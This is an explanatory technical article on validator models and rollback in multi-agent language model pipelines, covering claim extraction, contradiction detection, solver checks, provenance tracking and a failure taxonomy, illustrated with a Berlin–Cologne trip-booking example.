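# Validator Models and Automatic Rollback in Multi-Agent Language Model Pipelines

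## What are validator models and rollback, and why would a pipeline need them?

A validator model is a language model that checks the work of other language models. Rollback means undoing work that turns out to be wrong. Engineers combine the two in systems where several AI agents share a task, so that the system can find and undo one agent's mistake before the next agent builds on it.

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software gives it tools, such as a web search or a booking service, and feeds the results back to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent's mistakes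 can therefore go beyond the wrong text a chatbot might produce and include wrong actions, such as an incorrect booking.

At each turn of the loop, the model works from its context window, the text it can refer to while it writes. In *Context windows*, Anthropic compares this to working memory. Its Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the company reports that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

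That limit is one reason to divide a task. In a multi-agent pipeline, an orchestrator, which may be a model or an ordinary program, splits the task, gives the parts to workers and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working system in which a lead agent plans the research and several subagents search in parallel, each with its own context window. A handoff occurs whenever a message, a result or the responsibility for a task passes from one agent to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for one agent delegating a task to another, as when a customer-service agent passes a customer to a refund agent.

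A worker knows only what handoffs tell it about the rest of the task. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that after several handoffs through an orchestrator, critical details are often left out or lost in summaries. The research system had this problem early on. Its lead agent gave subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. In one case, a subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains, even though each was capable of doing its own search well.

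### A trip with five bookings

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), which presents a framework that adds checking and undoing to multi-agent planning, includes a small example. A traveller wants to go from San Francisco to Berlin for four days, then to Cologne for two, and then home, in June 2025 and for no more than $5,000. Three agents make the five bookings the trip needs.

| Booking | Worker | Action that reverses it |
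|---|---|---|
| Flight, San Francisco to Berlin | Flight agent | Cancel, with the airline's fees |
| Berlin hotel | Hotel agent | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
| Train, Berlin to Cologne | Train agent | Cancel under the railway's policy |
| Cologne hotel | Hotel agent | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
| Flight, Cologne to San Francisco | Flight agent | Cancel, with the airline's fees |

Two further agents draw up the itinerary and keep the running total.

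Suppose the outbound flight leaves on 10 June and, like most flights from California to Europe, lands the next day. The hotel agent has reserved the Berlin room from 10 June, with check-in that evening. Chang and Geng list "check-in after flight arrival" among the dependencies that the system should record. The itinerary contradicts that rule because the traveller is due to check in the evening before the flight lands. Checking either booking alone would not reveal the problem, since the flight and the room both exist.

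A coordination error can occur without any false or conflicting statement. In Chang and Geng's example, a flight is cancelled after both it and a hotel are booked, and the hotel booking stays active because no part of the system connects the two. Both records are accurate, but the cancellation in one agent's area should have triggered an action in another's.

### Work, check, verdict, undo, retry

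In the example of the mismatched dates, the hotel agent makes its reservation, and a validator then checks the flight and hotel records together against the rule about arrival and check-in. It rejects the reservation because it starts a night too early. The orchestrator cancels the room but keeps the flight, then reruns the hotel agent with the reason for the rejection. The agent books from 11 June, the validator approves, and the train agent can start.

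A failure in any part of this loop can make the other parts fail. The worker has to leave a record that the other parts can use. Chang and Geng's system saves confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines, prices and the dependencies between bookings, because the system needs them to compare the room with the flight or to cancel the room later.

How well a check works depends partly on what performs it. The hotel agent can do a self-check by rereading its own reservation. This takes little compute, but if the agent mistook 10 June for the arrival date, it will probably still believe that when it rereads the booking. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a self-check improves when the agent looks at its work in another form. The coding agent Cursor, for example, takes a screenshot of the interface it has just programmed. A validator is a component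 other than the worker. It can be a second model, a fresh call to the same model with different input, or a few lines of code that compare two dates. A validator also needs explicit criteria. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a design that builds verification into the structure of an agent, requires the agent's controlling program to enforce each verdict rather than pass it to the worker as advice. A check that work must pass before it takes effect is called a gate. *VReAct* also calls for every rejection to specify the level at which the fault entered (the request, the division into subtasks or a single step), so that the system redoes only that part. In the trip example, a rejection without this information might lead the orchestrator to cancel the flight as well.

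A pipeline can need rollback even if a validator checks every booking before it reaches the hotel, because some problems arise after the check. The airline cancels a week later, or the Cologne hotel sells out after the Berlin bookings have gone through. Validators also miss problems that a later check catches. Many systems check only at the end, and Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) point out in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* that a rejection at that stage can leave earlier refunds and cancellations in place.

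### Restoring and compensating

How a pipeline undoes a change depends on where the change was made. A restore returns the system to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agents' state, their workspace or both. It works for anything the pipeline itself holds, such as a draft itinerary or a file. Chang and Geng use a restore in another of their tests, where the system plans a family's Thanksgiving dinner. When the father's flight is delayed by three hours, the system returns everyone's schedule to the last saved state and plans again from there with the old constraints and the new arrival time.

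A hotel reservation is an external effect. It is stored in the hotel's database, so restoring a checkpoint of the pipeline does not undo it. Reversing it takes a compensation, a new action that counteracts the completed one. Chang and Geng define the cancellation for each booking in advance, an idea they take from the saga, a database technique from 1987. A compensation rarely restores the original state completely. The traveller gets a refund minus a fee, and someone else may have taken the room by the time the agent tries to book it again.

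Mixing up the two can make things worse. If the orchestrator restores a checkpoint from before the hotel booking and does nothing else, it loses its record of the reservation, including the confirmation number, but the hotel still holds the room. The hotel agent may then book a second room.

### What a retry can repair

Engineers who study reliability give "fault", "error" and "failure" separate meanings, and the difference matters most for the retry. In the definitions of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a fault is the cause, established or supposed, of an error. An error is a deviation in the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. (The same paper uses "compensation" for masking errors with redundancy, which has nothing to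 do with cancelling bookings.)

Suppose the flight agent's handoff has a field labelled "date" that holds the day of departure. The ambiguous label is the fault, and the wrong check-in date in the itinerary is the error. If nobody notices, the failure comes when the traveller lands in Berlin and learns that the hotel has given the room away after a no-show. One component's failure also counts as a fault for the next component, as when the hotel agent has to work from the flight agent's misleading handoff.

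A validator looks for the error while there is still time to prevent the failure. Rollback removes the error but not the fault that caused it. The label still reads "date", so a hotel agent that starts over from the same handoff may well book 10 June again. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if its activation is reproducible and elusive if it isn't. They note that rolling back and repeating the same computation has proved adequate for elusive faults in software but does not suit solid ones. Language model agents have many elusive faults because, as Anthropic observes, they behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so simply retrying sometimes works. If the fault is solid, the retry needs to include something new, usually the reason for the rejection.

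Even then, the worker may be unable to produce output that the validator accepts, and the cycle of rejection and revision can repeat indefinitely. Anthropic recommends setting a maximum number of attempts and a fallback, such as passing the case to a human or returning the best attempt with caveats.

### Two ways for a validator to be wrong

When a validator can only approve or reject, and an output is either correct or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues counted these outcomes over 229 runs in a simulated online shop, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. Agents built on six different models handled customer requests, and a hidden scoring program marked the results right or wrong. Whenever an agent claimed to have finished, a separate call to the agent's own model read up to eight of the latest messages, without access to the shop's database, and gave a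 verdict.

| | Validator rejects | Validator does not reject |
|---|---|---|
| Output wrong (137 runs) | Correct rejection: 83 | False accept: 48 |
| Output correct (92 runs) | False reject: 16 | Correct accept: 76 |

The first row is six short of its total because the agent never claimed to have finished in six of the wrong runs, so there was nothing to approve.

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the validator approves, here 48 of 137, or 35%. The false-reject rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 16 of 92, or 17%. Published rates may use different denominators, which affects comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report a "false-pass rate" of 21%, which is the same 48 runs divided by all 229.

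Neither rate means much alone, because a validator can have a false-reject rate of zero by approving everything or a false-accept rate of zero by rejecting everything. How far a user can trust an approval also depends on how often the workers go wrong. In the shop, the workers failed so often that 48 of the 124 runs in the right-hand column, nearly two in five, were wrong, even though the validator had caught most of the bad runs.

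Rollback makes a false reject more harmful, because the system undoes good work instead of just delaying it. For example, it might cancel a correct hotel booking and pay the cancellation fee, and it may not get the room back.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Five bookings already take twenty steps, since each involves a search, a choice, a price check and a reservation. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty will succeed about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). For fifty steps, the figure is about 36%. Without any checks, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time for a twenty-step run to succeed 95% of the time.

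Real steps are not independent. If 98% is each step's average success rate across all runs, the chance of a flawless run could be anywhere from 60%, if no two steps fail in the same run, to 98%, if the steps always fail together. If 98% is instead the chance that a step succeeds when everything before it went right, the 67% figure holds even if the steps are not independent.

Dependence between steps matters more after the first error. Reid and colleagues observe that in long-horizon planning early errors compound over every later step, and Anthropic found that one failed step can send agents down an entirely different path. A wrong arrival date leads to a wrong hotel date and then a wrong train, even though each later step may handle its input correctly. An early check would require cancelling one booking, while a final check could require cancelling five. Some errors don't affect the result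 because a later step overwrites them or no later step uses them, so a run that contains an error can still succeed.

A rough calculation shows what checking could add. Put a validator with the shop's two rates after each of the twenty steps, undo whatever it rejects, and let the worker retry until something passes. The probability that an approved step is correct is then

(0.98 × 0.83) / (0.98 × 0.83 + 0.02 × 0.35) ≈ 0.991

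and twenty such steps all come out right about 84% of the time. A validator that misses a third of the errors has halved the number of bad runs. It has also issued four or five rejections per run, more than nine in ten of them against correct work, simply because a worker that is right 98% of the time produces so little else to reject.

The 84% figure rests on the assumptions that every undo is complete, every retry is independent, and the validator's mistakes are random. A solid fault violates the assumption about retries. The assumption about the validator is also doubtful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that language model agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways. A validator that shares its worker's blind spots will tend to approve the errors the worker is most likely to make.

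## How does a validator find contradictions between agents' statements?

In the trip example, the validator could compare dates directly because the flight and hotel records each had a date field. But agents mostly hand over prose, and a few pages can contain dozens of related statements. A validator therefore has to split the prose into separate claims and group those about the same matter. It then checks each group for consistency, identifies the claims behind any conflict, and decides which of them to drop.

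### Extracting the claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extractor that processes a text sentence by sentence, prompting a language model in three stages. Selection discards sentences with nothing verifiable in them and removes opinion from the others. Disambiguation checks whether the context settles any wording with more than one reading. If readers would probably not agree on one reading, Claimify excludes the whole sentence. Decomposition splits the remaining sentences into claims that make sense on their own, with anything inferred from the context in square brackets. For example, "She lands at ten" might become "[The guest] lands at ten [in the evening]".

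They say a good extraction contains only claims that the source text entails, covers everything verifiable in it, and keeps enough context. They propose that a missing detail matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In their example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find Smith opposing the regulation of AI and wrongly mark the claim false. Similarly, if one agent gives a room's June price and another gives its July price, an extractor that drops "in July" can make the two statements appear to contradict each other.

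Discarding a sentence has the opposite effect, because the validator then misses any conflict that involves it. Claimify's practice of discarding sentences that are too ambiguous to interpret suits fact-checking, but in the trip example the ambiguous label "date" was the fault. A pipeline would do better to send such a sentence back to the worker and ask for clarification.

Extractors can also hide a contradiction by correcting it, which leaves the validator checking a paraphrase instead of the worker's actual output. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore prompts the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks implausible or contradictory, and to use no outside knowledge.

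An extractor for multi-agent text also has to record who makes each claim. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three agents planning a trip, where the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A judge model flagged every statement incompatible with six known facts. When the agents could read each other's full outputs, the share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues had published a similar rise as evidence that errors spread from agent to agent, but withdrew that interpretation after rescoring the outputs with three other judge models. These judges separated wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. For asserted values alone, the difference between the two conditions was −0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. Of 50 outputs by teammates who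 had seen the wrong city, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it.

No human has yet checked those labels, and 2 of 40 teammate outputs did adopt the wrong city when the agents were built on a Llama model. Still, a validator given the original judge's instructions would have rejected many agents for pointing out the error it was supposed to find.

### Grouping claims that concern the same matter

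Thirty claims form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion subsets, so a validator cannot test every combination. It needs a rule for choosing which claims to compare.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their answers, strictly defines a contradiction within one response, and its conditions also apply to claims by different agents. The two claims must concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, at the same time and measured the same way. They cannot both be true, and the response must not have withdrawn one or presented it as an alternative. For example, a room price of €140 before tax does not contradict one of €155 with tax, and an arrival time that the flight agent has since corrected does not contradict the new one.

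However, grouping claims by object alone misses some contradictions. A flight's landing time and a hotel reception desk's opening hours concern different objects, but they can conflict if a guest lands too late to check in. Chang and Geng's system records dependencies between bookings, which give a validator a better basis for grouping because they link claims about different objects.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) measured how grouping affects a related task, which was to find conflicting rules in a document on how an AI model should behave. When the system grouped rules by section, it reported eight conflicts, one of which held up on inspection. When it linked related rules in a graph, it reported 13, and five held up. Both times, the model had to support each report with a concrete situation in which the two rules clash and an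 argument that no response could satisfy both. Without that requirement, the system using the graph reported 221 conflicts, of which three held up. These numbers are small, but false reports matter a good deal in a system that undoes work on every report.

### Testing two claims at a time

Validators usually test a pair of statements with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "The flight lands at 22:00 on Monday" entails "the flight lands in the evening", because the second must be true if the first is. It contradicts "the flight lands on Tuesday" and is neutral towards "the room has a balcony", which could still be true or false.

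Small models trained for this task return a probability for each of the three relations, so someone has to choose cut-offs. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tuned their cut-offs on 145 outputs with human-reviewed labels. The scores changed when they swapped the two texts, even though contradiction is logically symmetric, and counting a contradiction found in either order produced more false alarms. Metropolitansky and Larson compared an older NLI model with a prompted GPT-4o on 80 claims they had labelled themselves. The NLI model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while GPT-4o's differed on five.

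A better model does not remove the basic limit of testing pairs. Suppose three agents contribute these claims about a guest who can reach the hotel only after the flight lands:

- The flight lands at 22:00 on Monday.
- The hotel takes no check-ins after 21:00.
- The guest checks in on Monday.

The claims about the landing time, the desk hours, and the Monday check-in cannot all be true, but any two of them can. The landing time and desk hours are compatible if the guest checks in on Tuesday, the landing time and Monday check-in if the hotel has a night desk, and the desk hours and Monday check-in if the guest takes an earlier flight. A perfect NLI model would therefore call every pair neutral.

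He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that conflicts of this kind can be arbitrarily large. Their construction amounts to assigning guests to rooms. With four guests and three rooms, there are six claims, one for each pair of guests, that the two sleep in different rooms. Any five of these claims can hold together, because the remaining pair can share a room, but all six would require a fourth room. Testing every pair of claims, or even every group of five, would therefore miss the conflict. The same argument works for any number of guests with one fewer room than guests.

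Some systems also check the pairwise verdicts for patterns across more than two answers. SIGMA (He, He and colleagues, 2026, *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*) labels each pair of agents' answers as supporting, contradictory or uncertain. If A supports B and B supports C but A contradicts C, the system flags the triangle for a second look instead of merging all three answers as if they agreed. This helps when at least one pair openly conflicts. The three hotel claims would pass, because no two of them contradict each other and SIGMA does not assess triangles with uncertain sides.

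### Finding the smallest conflicting group

A validator can prompt a language model to check whether all the claims in the group can be true together. If the answer is no, it doesn't show which claims conflict. Those claims form what logicians call a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The three hotel claims are one such set. A longer list may contain several, of different sizes.

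Removing one claim from a minimal unsatisfiable subset resolves that conflict. To resolve every conflict, the system has to remove a hitting set, a set of claims that includes at least one member of each conflict. Suppose another agent adds that the guest has a dinner reservation in the city at 20:00 on Monday. This claim and the landing time form a second conflict. The landing time is a hitting set by itself because it belongs to both conflicts. The Monday check-in and the dinner reservation together form another hitting set.

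He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan combine the two ideas in an algorithm called QXR, which uses a language model only to judge whether a given set of claims is consistent. To locate a conflict, QXR relies on QuickXplain, a 2004 procedure that repeatedly halves the list of claims. A conflict may include claims from both halves, so QuickXplain searches one half while including all of the other in each consistency check. It then searches the second half, keeping only the conflicting claims it found in the first.

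Here is how that works with the three hotel claims and five harmless ones:

1. The flight lands at 22:00 on Monday.
2. The room costs €140 a night.
3. The hotel takes no check-ins after 21:00.
4. The train to Cologne leaves on Friday.
5. Breakfast is included.
6. The guest checks in on Monday.
7. The hotel is near the station.
8. The guest is travelling alone.

| Question | Claims tested together | Answer | What follows |
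|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | Consistent | It needs something from 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | Consistent | It needs 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 2 to 8 | Consistent | It needs claim 1 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 to 8 | Inconsistent | Claim 2 is harmless |
| 6 | 1 and 5 to 8 | Consistent | It needs 3 or 4 |
| 7 | 1 and 4 to 8 | Consistent | It needs claim 3 |
| 8 | 1, 3 and 5 to 8 | Inconsistent | Claim 4 is harmless |
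| 9 | 1 and 3 | Consistent | It needs something from 5 to 8 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 7 and 8 | Consistent | It needs 5 or 6 |
| 11 | 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8 | Inconsistent | It needs claim 6, and 5 is harmless |
| 12 | 1, 3 and 6 | Inconsistent | Claims 7 and 8 are harmless |

Twelve questions are enough to isolate claims 1, 3 and 6 if the program stores its earlier answers. Testing all 28 pairs would have found no contradiction, because these claims conflict only when all three are taken together. QXR then removes one of the three and checks the remaining seven claims, which are consistent, so it stops. With several groups of claims, it finds one conflict in each inconsistent group, picks a small hitting set (a set containing at least one claim from each conflict), deletes those claims and starts another round.

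For a conflict of *k* claims in a list of *n*, the number of questions grows in proportion to *k* log *n*. Doubling the list from 30 claims to 60 adds only a few questions but roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 435 to 1,770. The advantage disappears if nearly every claim is part of the conflict, as with the guests and rooms. The search also depends on correct answers. If the model wrongly answers "consistent" to question 5, QuickXplain will include the price of the room in the conflict.

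He and colleagues tested QXR on lists of about 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER, into which they had inserted known contradictions. They compared it with a single prompt that showed the model the whole list and asked for the largest consistent subset. The single prompt usually removed the contradictions but also removed many sound claims. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept with the single prompt and 96% with QXR, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% and 97%. All seven models scored higher on VitaminC with QXR on a measure that combines keeping sound claims and removing bad ones.

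The gain was less consistent on other datasets. On FEVER, Opus 4.6 scored 0.989 with the single prompt and 0.964 with QXR. On a third set, built from conflicting search results, QXR raised the score of a small Qwen model from 0.741 to 0.815 but slightly lowered that of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since released stronger models than these two Claude models. The clearest evidence for QXR, from VitaminC, also doesn't fully match the argument for it, because every contradiction planted in that set is between just two claims. The large gains there show that QXR deletes less, but not how well it finds conflicts that appear only when three or more claims are combined.

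### Deciding which claim to drop

A minimal unsatisfiable subset narrows the choice to a few claims but does not show which of them is wrong. QXR, as tested, gives all claims equal weight and deletes as few as it can. With the dinner reservation on the list, it would delete the landing time, because that single deletion resolves both conflicts. But the landing time may be the only one of the four claims that comes from an airline's record.

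He and colleagues suggest giving each claim a weight and deleting the set of claims with the lowest total weight that leaves the rest consistent, so that outdated or poorly sourced claims go first. They did not test this version. In the hotel example, the landing time and the desk hours would get high weights because they come from outside records, and the Monday check-in would get a low one because it is the hotel agent's own plan. Deleting the desk hours would also make the list consistent, but the guest would still arrive at a closed desk.

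Agents built on the same model may repeat the same mistake, so counting how many agents back a claim is a poor substitute for checking its source. SIGMA therefore groups similar answers and has representatives of opposing groups challenge each other. A final model then compares their evidence and is not given group size as a reason to favor an answer. On six reasoning benchmarks, the system averaged 89.4%, while the best rival method averaged 88.5%. The exchange sometimes led the system to adopt a correct minority answer, but it also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

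### Passing the test to a solver

A language model can be wrong about whether a set of claims is consistent. A solver is a program that settles the question by exact search, provided that someone first translates the claims into logic or arithmetic. If *t* is the hour at which the guest checks in on Monday, the landing time requires *t* ≥ 22 and the desk hours require *t* ≤ 21, so no value of *t* satisfies both. The translation must include the assumption that the guest cannot check in before landing. A language model will usually supply this assumption from general knowledge, but a solver would find the three claims consistent without it.

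Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built a system of this kind for a single model that answers several related questions about one case. Their benchmark has 390 case files on topics such as scheduling and access rules. For each question, the model decides whether the case file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it unknown. A prompt turns "entailed" into a formula and "contradicted" into its negation, while "unknown" adds nothing. After every answer, a solver checks whether all the formulas so far can be true together with the case file. If they can't, it returns a conflicting set of formulas, which may include some that aren't needed for the conflict. The model then tries to repair its latest answer and revises earlier ones only if that fails. After two failed attempts, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

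With DeepSeek-R1, the share of cases whose final answers were mutually consistent rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The average over five models rose from 0.52 to 0.91. Some increase was inevitable because the system revises its answers until the same solver that measures consistency accepts them. Accuracy, a more independent measure, rose by four or five percentage points in each model. Checking and repair took about 1.5 times as long as plain answering. A majority vote over 20 sampled answers per question took more than 2.5 times as long and was slightly more accurate, but it raised DeepSeek-R1's consistency only to 0.63.

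The weak point is the translation into logic. Two annotators judged about 93% of a sample of translations correct, but the puzzles were designed to have a formal version. Ordinary conversation may be harder to translate. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) used GPT-4o with a constraint solver to find inconsistencies in task-oriented dialogues, in which a user and an assistant arrange something such as a booking, and reached 75.9% accuracy.

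### Whether both claims reach the validator

All these methods assume that the validator sees the conflicting claims. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested how often this is true. They used 11 legal due-diligence tasks, in which agents read through folders of documents and report anything that should worry a buyer. In each task, the researchers took five to seven figures that appear in several places, such as a company's annual revenue, and changed them in some folders but not others, which created 73 numerical conflicts in total. The agents got the ordinary instructions, with no hint that any figures had been changed.

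Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each of three policies, with similar spending. Under "None", one agent read the documents and wrote the report. Under "Optional", an orchestrator could read documents itself and send out workers. Under "Required", workers read separate parts of the collection, and the orchestrator worked from their findings without opening a document. The researchers recorded which figures each agent read and passed on, and another model judged whether the final report flagged each conflict correctly. Each percentage in the table is out of 438 observations.

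| Share of conflicts for which... | None | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents between them read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The workers' reports contained both | (no workers) | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| The agent writing the report had both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

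Compulsory delegation let the team read more, but the team found fewer conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when workers passed on their findings. In 301 cases, the workers had collectively read both conflicting figures, but they reported both in only 106 (35.2%). A worker who sees only one revenue figure has no reason to think it remarkable and may leave it out of a summary.

Delegation helped teams detect conflicts when one worker had read both figures, but hurt when the figures had gone to different workers. In the 111 of 301 cases where one worker had read both, teams flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, while single agents flagged 22.5% of the same ones. In the other 190 cases, teams flagged 10.0% and single agents 18.9%.

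Better reporting would have solved only part of the problem. When the orchestrator had both figures, it still flagged only 17.1% of the conflicts if the figures came from different workers, against 72.2% if one worker had supplied both. Single agents also missed most of the conflicts for which they had read both figures, since a model can have two figures in a long context without comparing them.

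The difference between 16.2% and 13.2% is small (71 conflicts against 58) and comes from the two GPT models. Haiku did slightly better when delegation was required. The study covers only 11 tasks, with two runs each, and only conflicts between numbers. The "required" condition also changed three things at once by forcing delegation, dividing up the documents and denying the orchestrator access to them. The loss at the handoff is better supported because it is much larger and appears in all three models.

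The pipelines in this experiment had no separate validator. Under "Required", a validator that read only the workers' reports would have seen both figures for only about a quarter of the conflicts. To find the rest, it would have needed access to the documents or to the record of what the workers had read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend letting workers read some of the same documents and allowing the orchestrator to inspect sources. "Optional", which permitted both, had the highest detection rate for all three models. The two GPT models mostly read the documents themselves there, and created workers in fewer than half of their runs.

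### Keeping the source attached

A claim that survives a handoff between agents may still change. Cao and Dou passed claims through chains of five agents, each of which wrote a short summary for the next. The claims came from the FEVER dataset, whose evidence neither supports nor refutes them. The agents ran on small open models of four to eight billion parameters. Some chains used the same model for all five agents, and others used five different models in a fixed order.

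After five handoffs in plain text, 62.7% of the claims still meant the same in the single-model chains, compared with only 31.3% in the mixed chain. About a fifth of the mixed chain's final versions contradicted the original claim. A validator comparing that output with another agent's would find a contradiction that the summaries had created.

The researchers then replaced the plain text with a structured record that listed the claim, whether anything supported it, its source, the evidence and the agents it had passed through. This kind of history is called provenance. The share of claims that kept their meaning rose to 97.0% in the single-model chains and 95.7% in the mixed one, and contradictions of the original fell to about 2% in both. The records mostly survived, though only 64.6% were complete at the fourth stage of the mixed chain.

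It is not clear how much of this improvement is due to provenance, because Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately. Some of it could come from the separate field for the claim, which makes the next agent more likely to copy the claim, whereas the plain-text version had agents write a new summary each time. Their framework also does not check whether a claim is true, so it preserves false claims as well as true ones.

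A validator can use such a record to distinguish an agent's own assertion from its report of someone else's, and to check whether three agents found a figure independently or copied it from one page. The weighted version of QXR can also base its weights on the record.

A trail of sources can also show where an error entered. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three systems that search the web and write reports with citations. For each badly supported sentence in a report, they checked whether the agent that wrote it had been faithful to its own inputs. If it had, they checked the agent that supplied those inputs, and kept going back until they found the one that introduced the error. The method's verdicts on individual agents matched human judgements on 76% of 50 sentences.

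In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, even though it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researcher agents that supplied its notes. The researcher agents merged several documents into one set of notes and made a mistake in 70.8% of sampled sentences. Short extracts from single documents were faulty 3.8% of the time. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. That gain is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about four points. The share of relevant citations rose more clearly, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

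## How does a validator detect coordination errors?

Besides comparing agents' statements, a validator has to check what the agents did, in what order, and what they left undone. Comparing statements alone misses some coordination errors, such as the hotel booking that stays active after the airline cancels the flight.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Much of the research on these errors starts from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by analyzing the records of 150 runs with expert annotators. The annotators' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full dataset has more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven frameworks (software kits for building multi-agent systems), and the researchers relied on a language model as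 the judge to label that many.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes a finished step |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and works from an older state |
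| | Unawareness of termination conditions | An agent carries on when it should stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over and loses its progress |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on an unclear instruction |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the goal |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not share something that another needs |
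| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent receives information and does not use it |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is done |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly |
| | Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result |

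*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of just over 200 runs in which misalignment between agents accounted for more than a third of failures. Coordination errors also appear in the other two groups of failures. For example, if the orchestrator leaves the budget out of a handoff, the hotel agent's overspending will look like a broken task specification.

In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a run from the MAST collection in which agents were building a file transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these were accepted as correct in the next review. A validator that saw only the tests would have found little wrong with them. To detect the error, it would have needed to compare the tests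 with the reviewer's request.

Models are poor at identifying failures even when they have the whole record. Liu and colleagues had models label the 14 failure modes in 851 MAST runs and scored them by macro-F1. This score runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and false labels, and gives rare modes the same weight as common ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 and the smaller gpt-mini 0.173. The scores rose to 0.399 and 0.350 when the prompt also described which agents could message each other and how often each failure occurs in teams with that structure. Chains in which work only moves forward lost information more often than expected, and teams with a central orchestrator had more verification failures than expected.

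MAST also has gaps, because its runs come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context. Its list of failures has no counterpart to MAST's step repetition, conversation resets and lost conversation history, but it adds failures that MAST lacks, such as a capability that the other agents never discover. For example, a hotel agent might be able to hold a room for a day free of charge without the orchestrator ever learning of it.

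### Checks within and between agents

A validator can find errors more easily if its instructions contain specific questions instead of a general one about what went wrong. Chang and Geng divide these questions into two tiers. One covers each agent's own output, and the other covers how the outputs fit together. Most of the questions come with an example from the trip to Berlin and Cologne.

| Tier | Check | Example |
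|---|---|---|
| Within an agent | Format | The flight agent returns a structured record with the departure time, arrival time and flight number |
| | Meaning | The hotel bookings cover the whole trip without a gap |
| | Facts | The train agent keeps to the stated 45 minutes from the hotel to the station |
| | Constraints | The total cost stays under $5,000 |
| | Reasoning | The itinerary agent uses the weather forecast correctly when it chooses between indoor and outdoor activities |
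| Between agents | Dependencies | The flight agent books before the hotel agent finalises its dates |
| | Consistency | All agents record locations in the same format, instead of some using addresses and others coordinates |
| | Order in time | The budget agent completes transactions only after every booking has passed verification |
| | Mutual agreement | The transport and itinerary agents agree on the travel times between sights |

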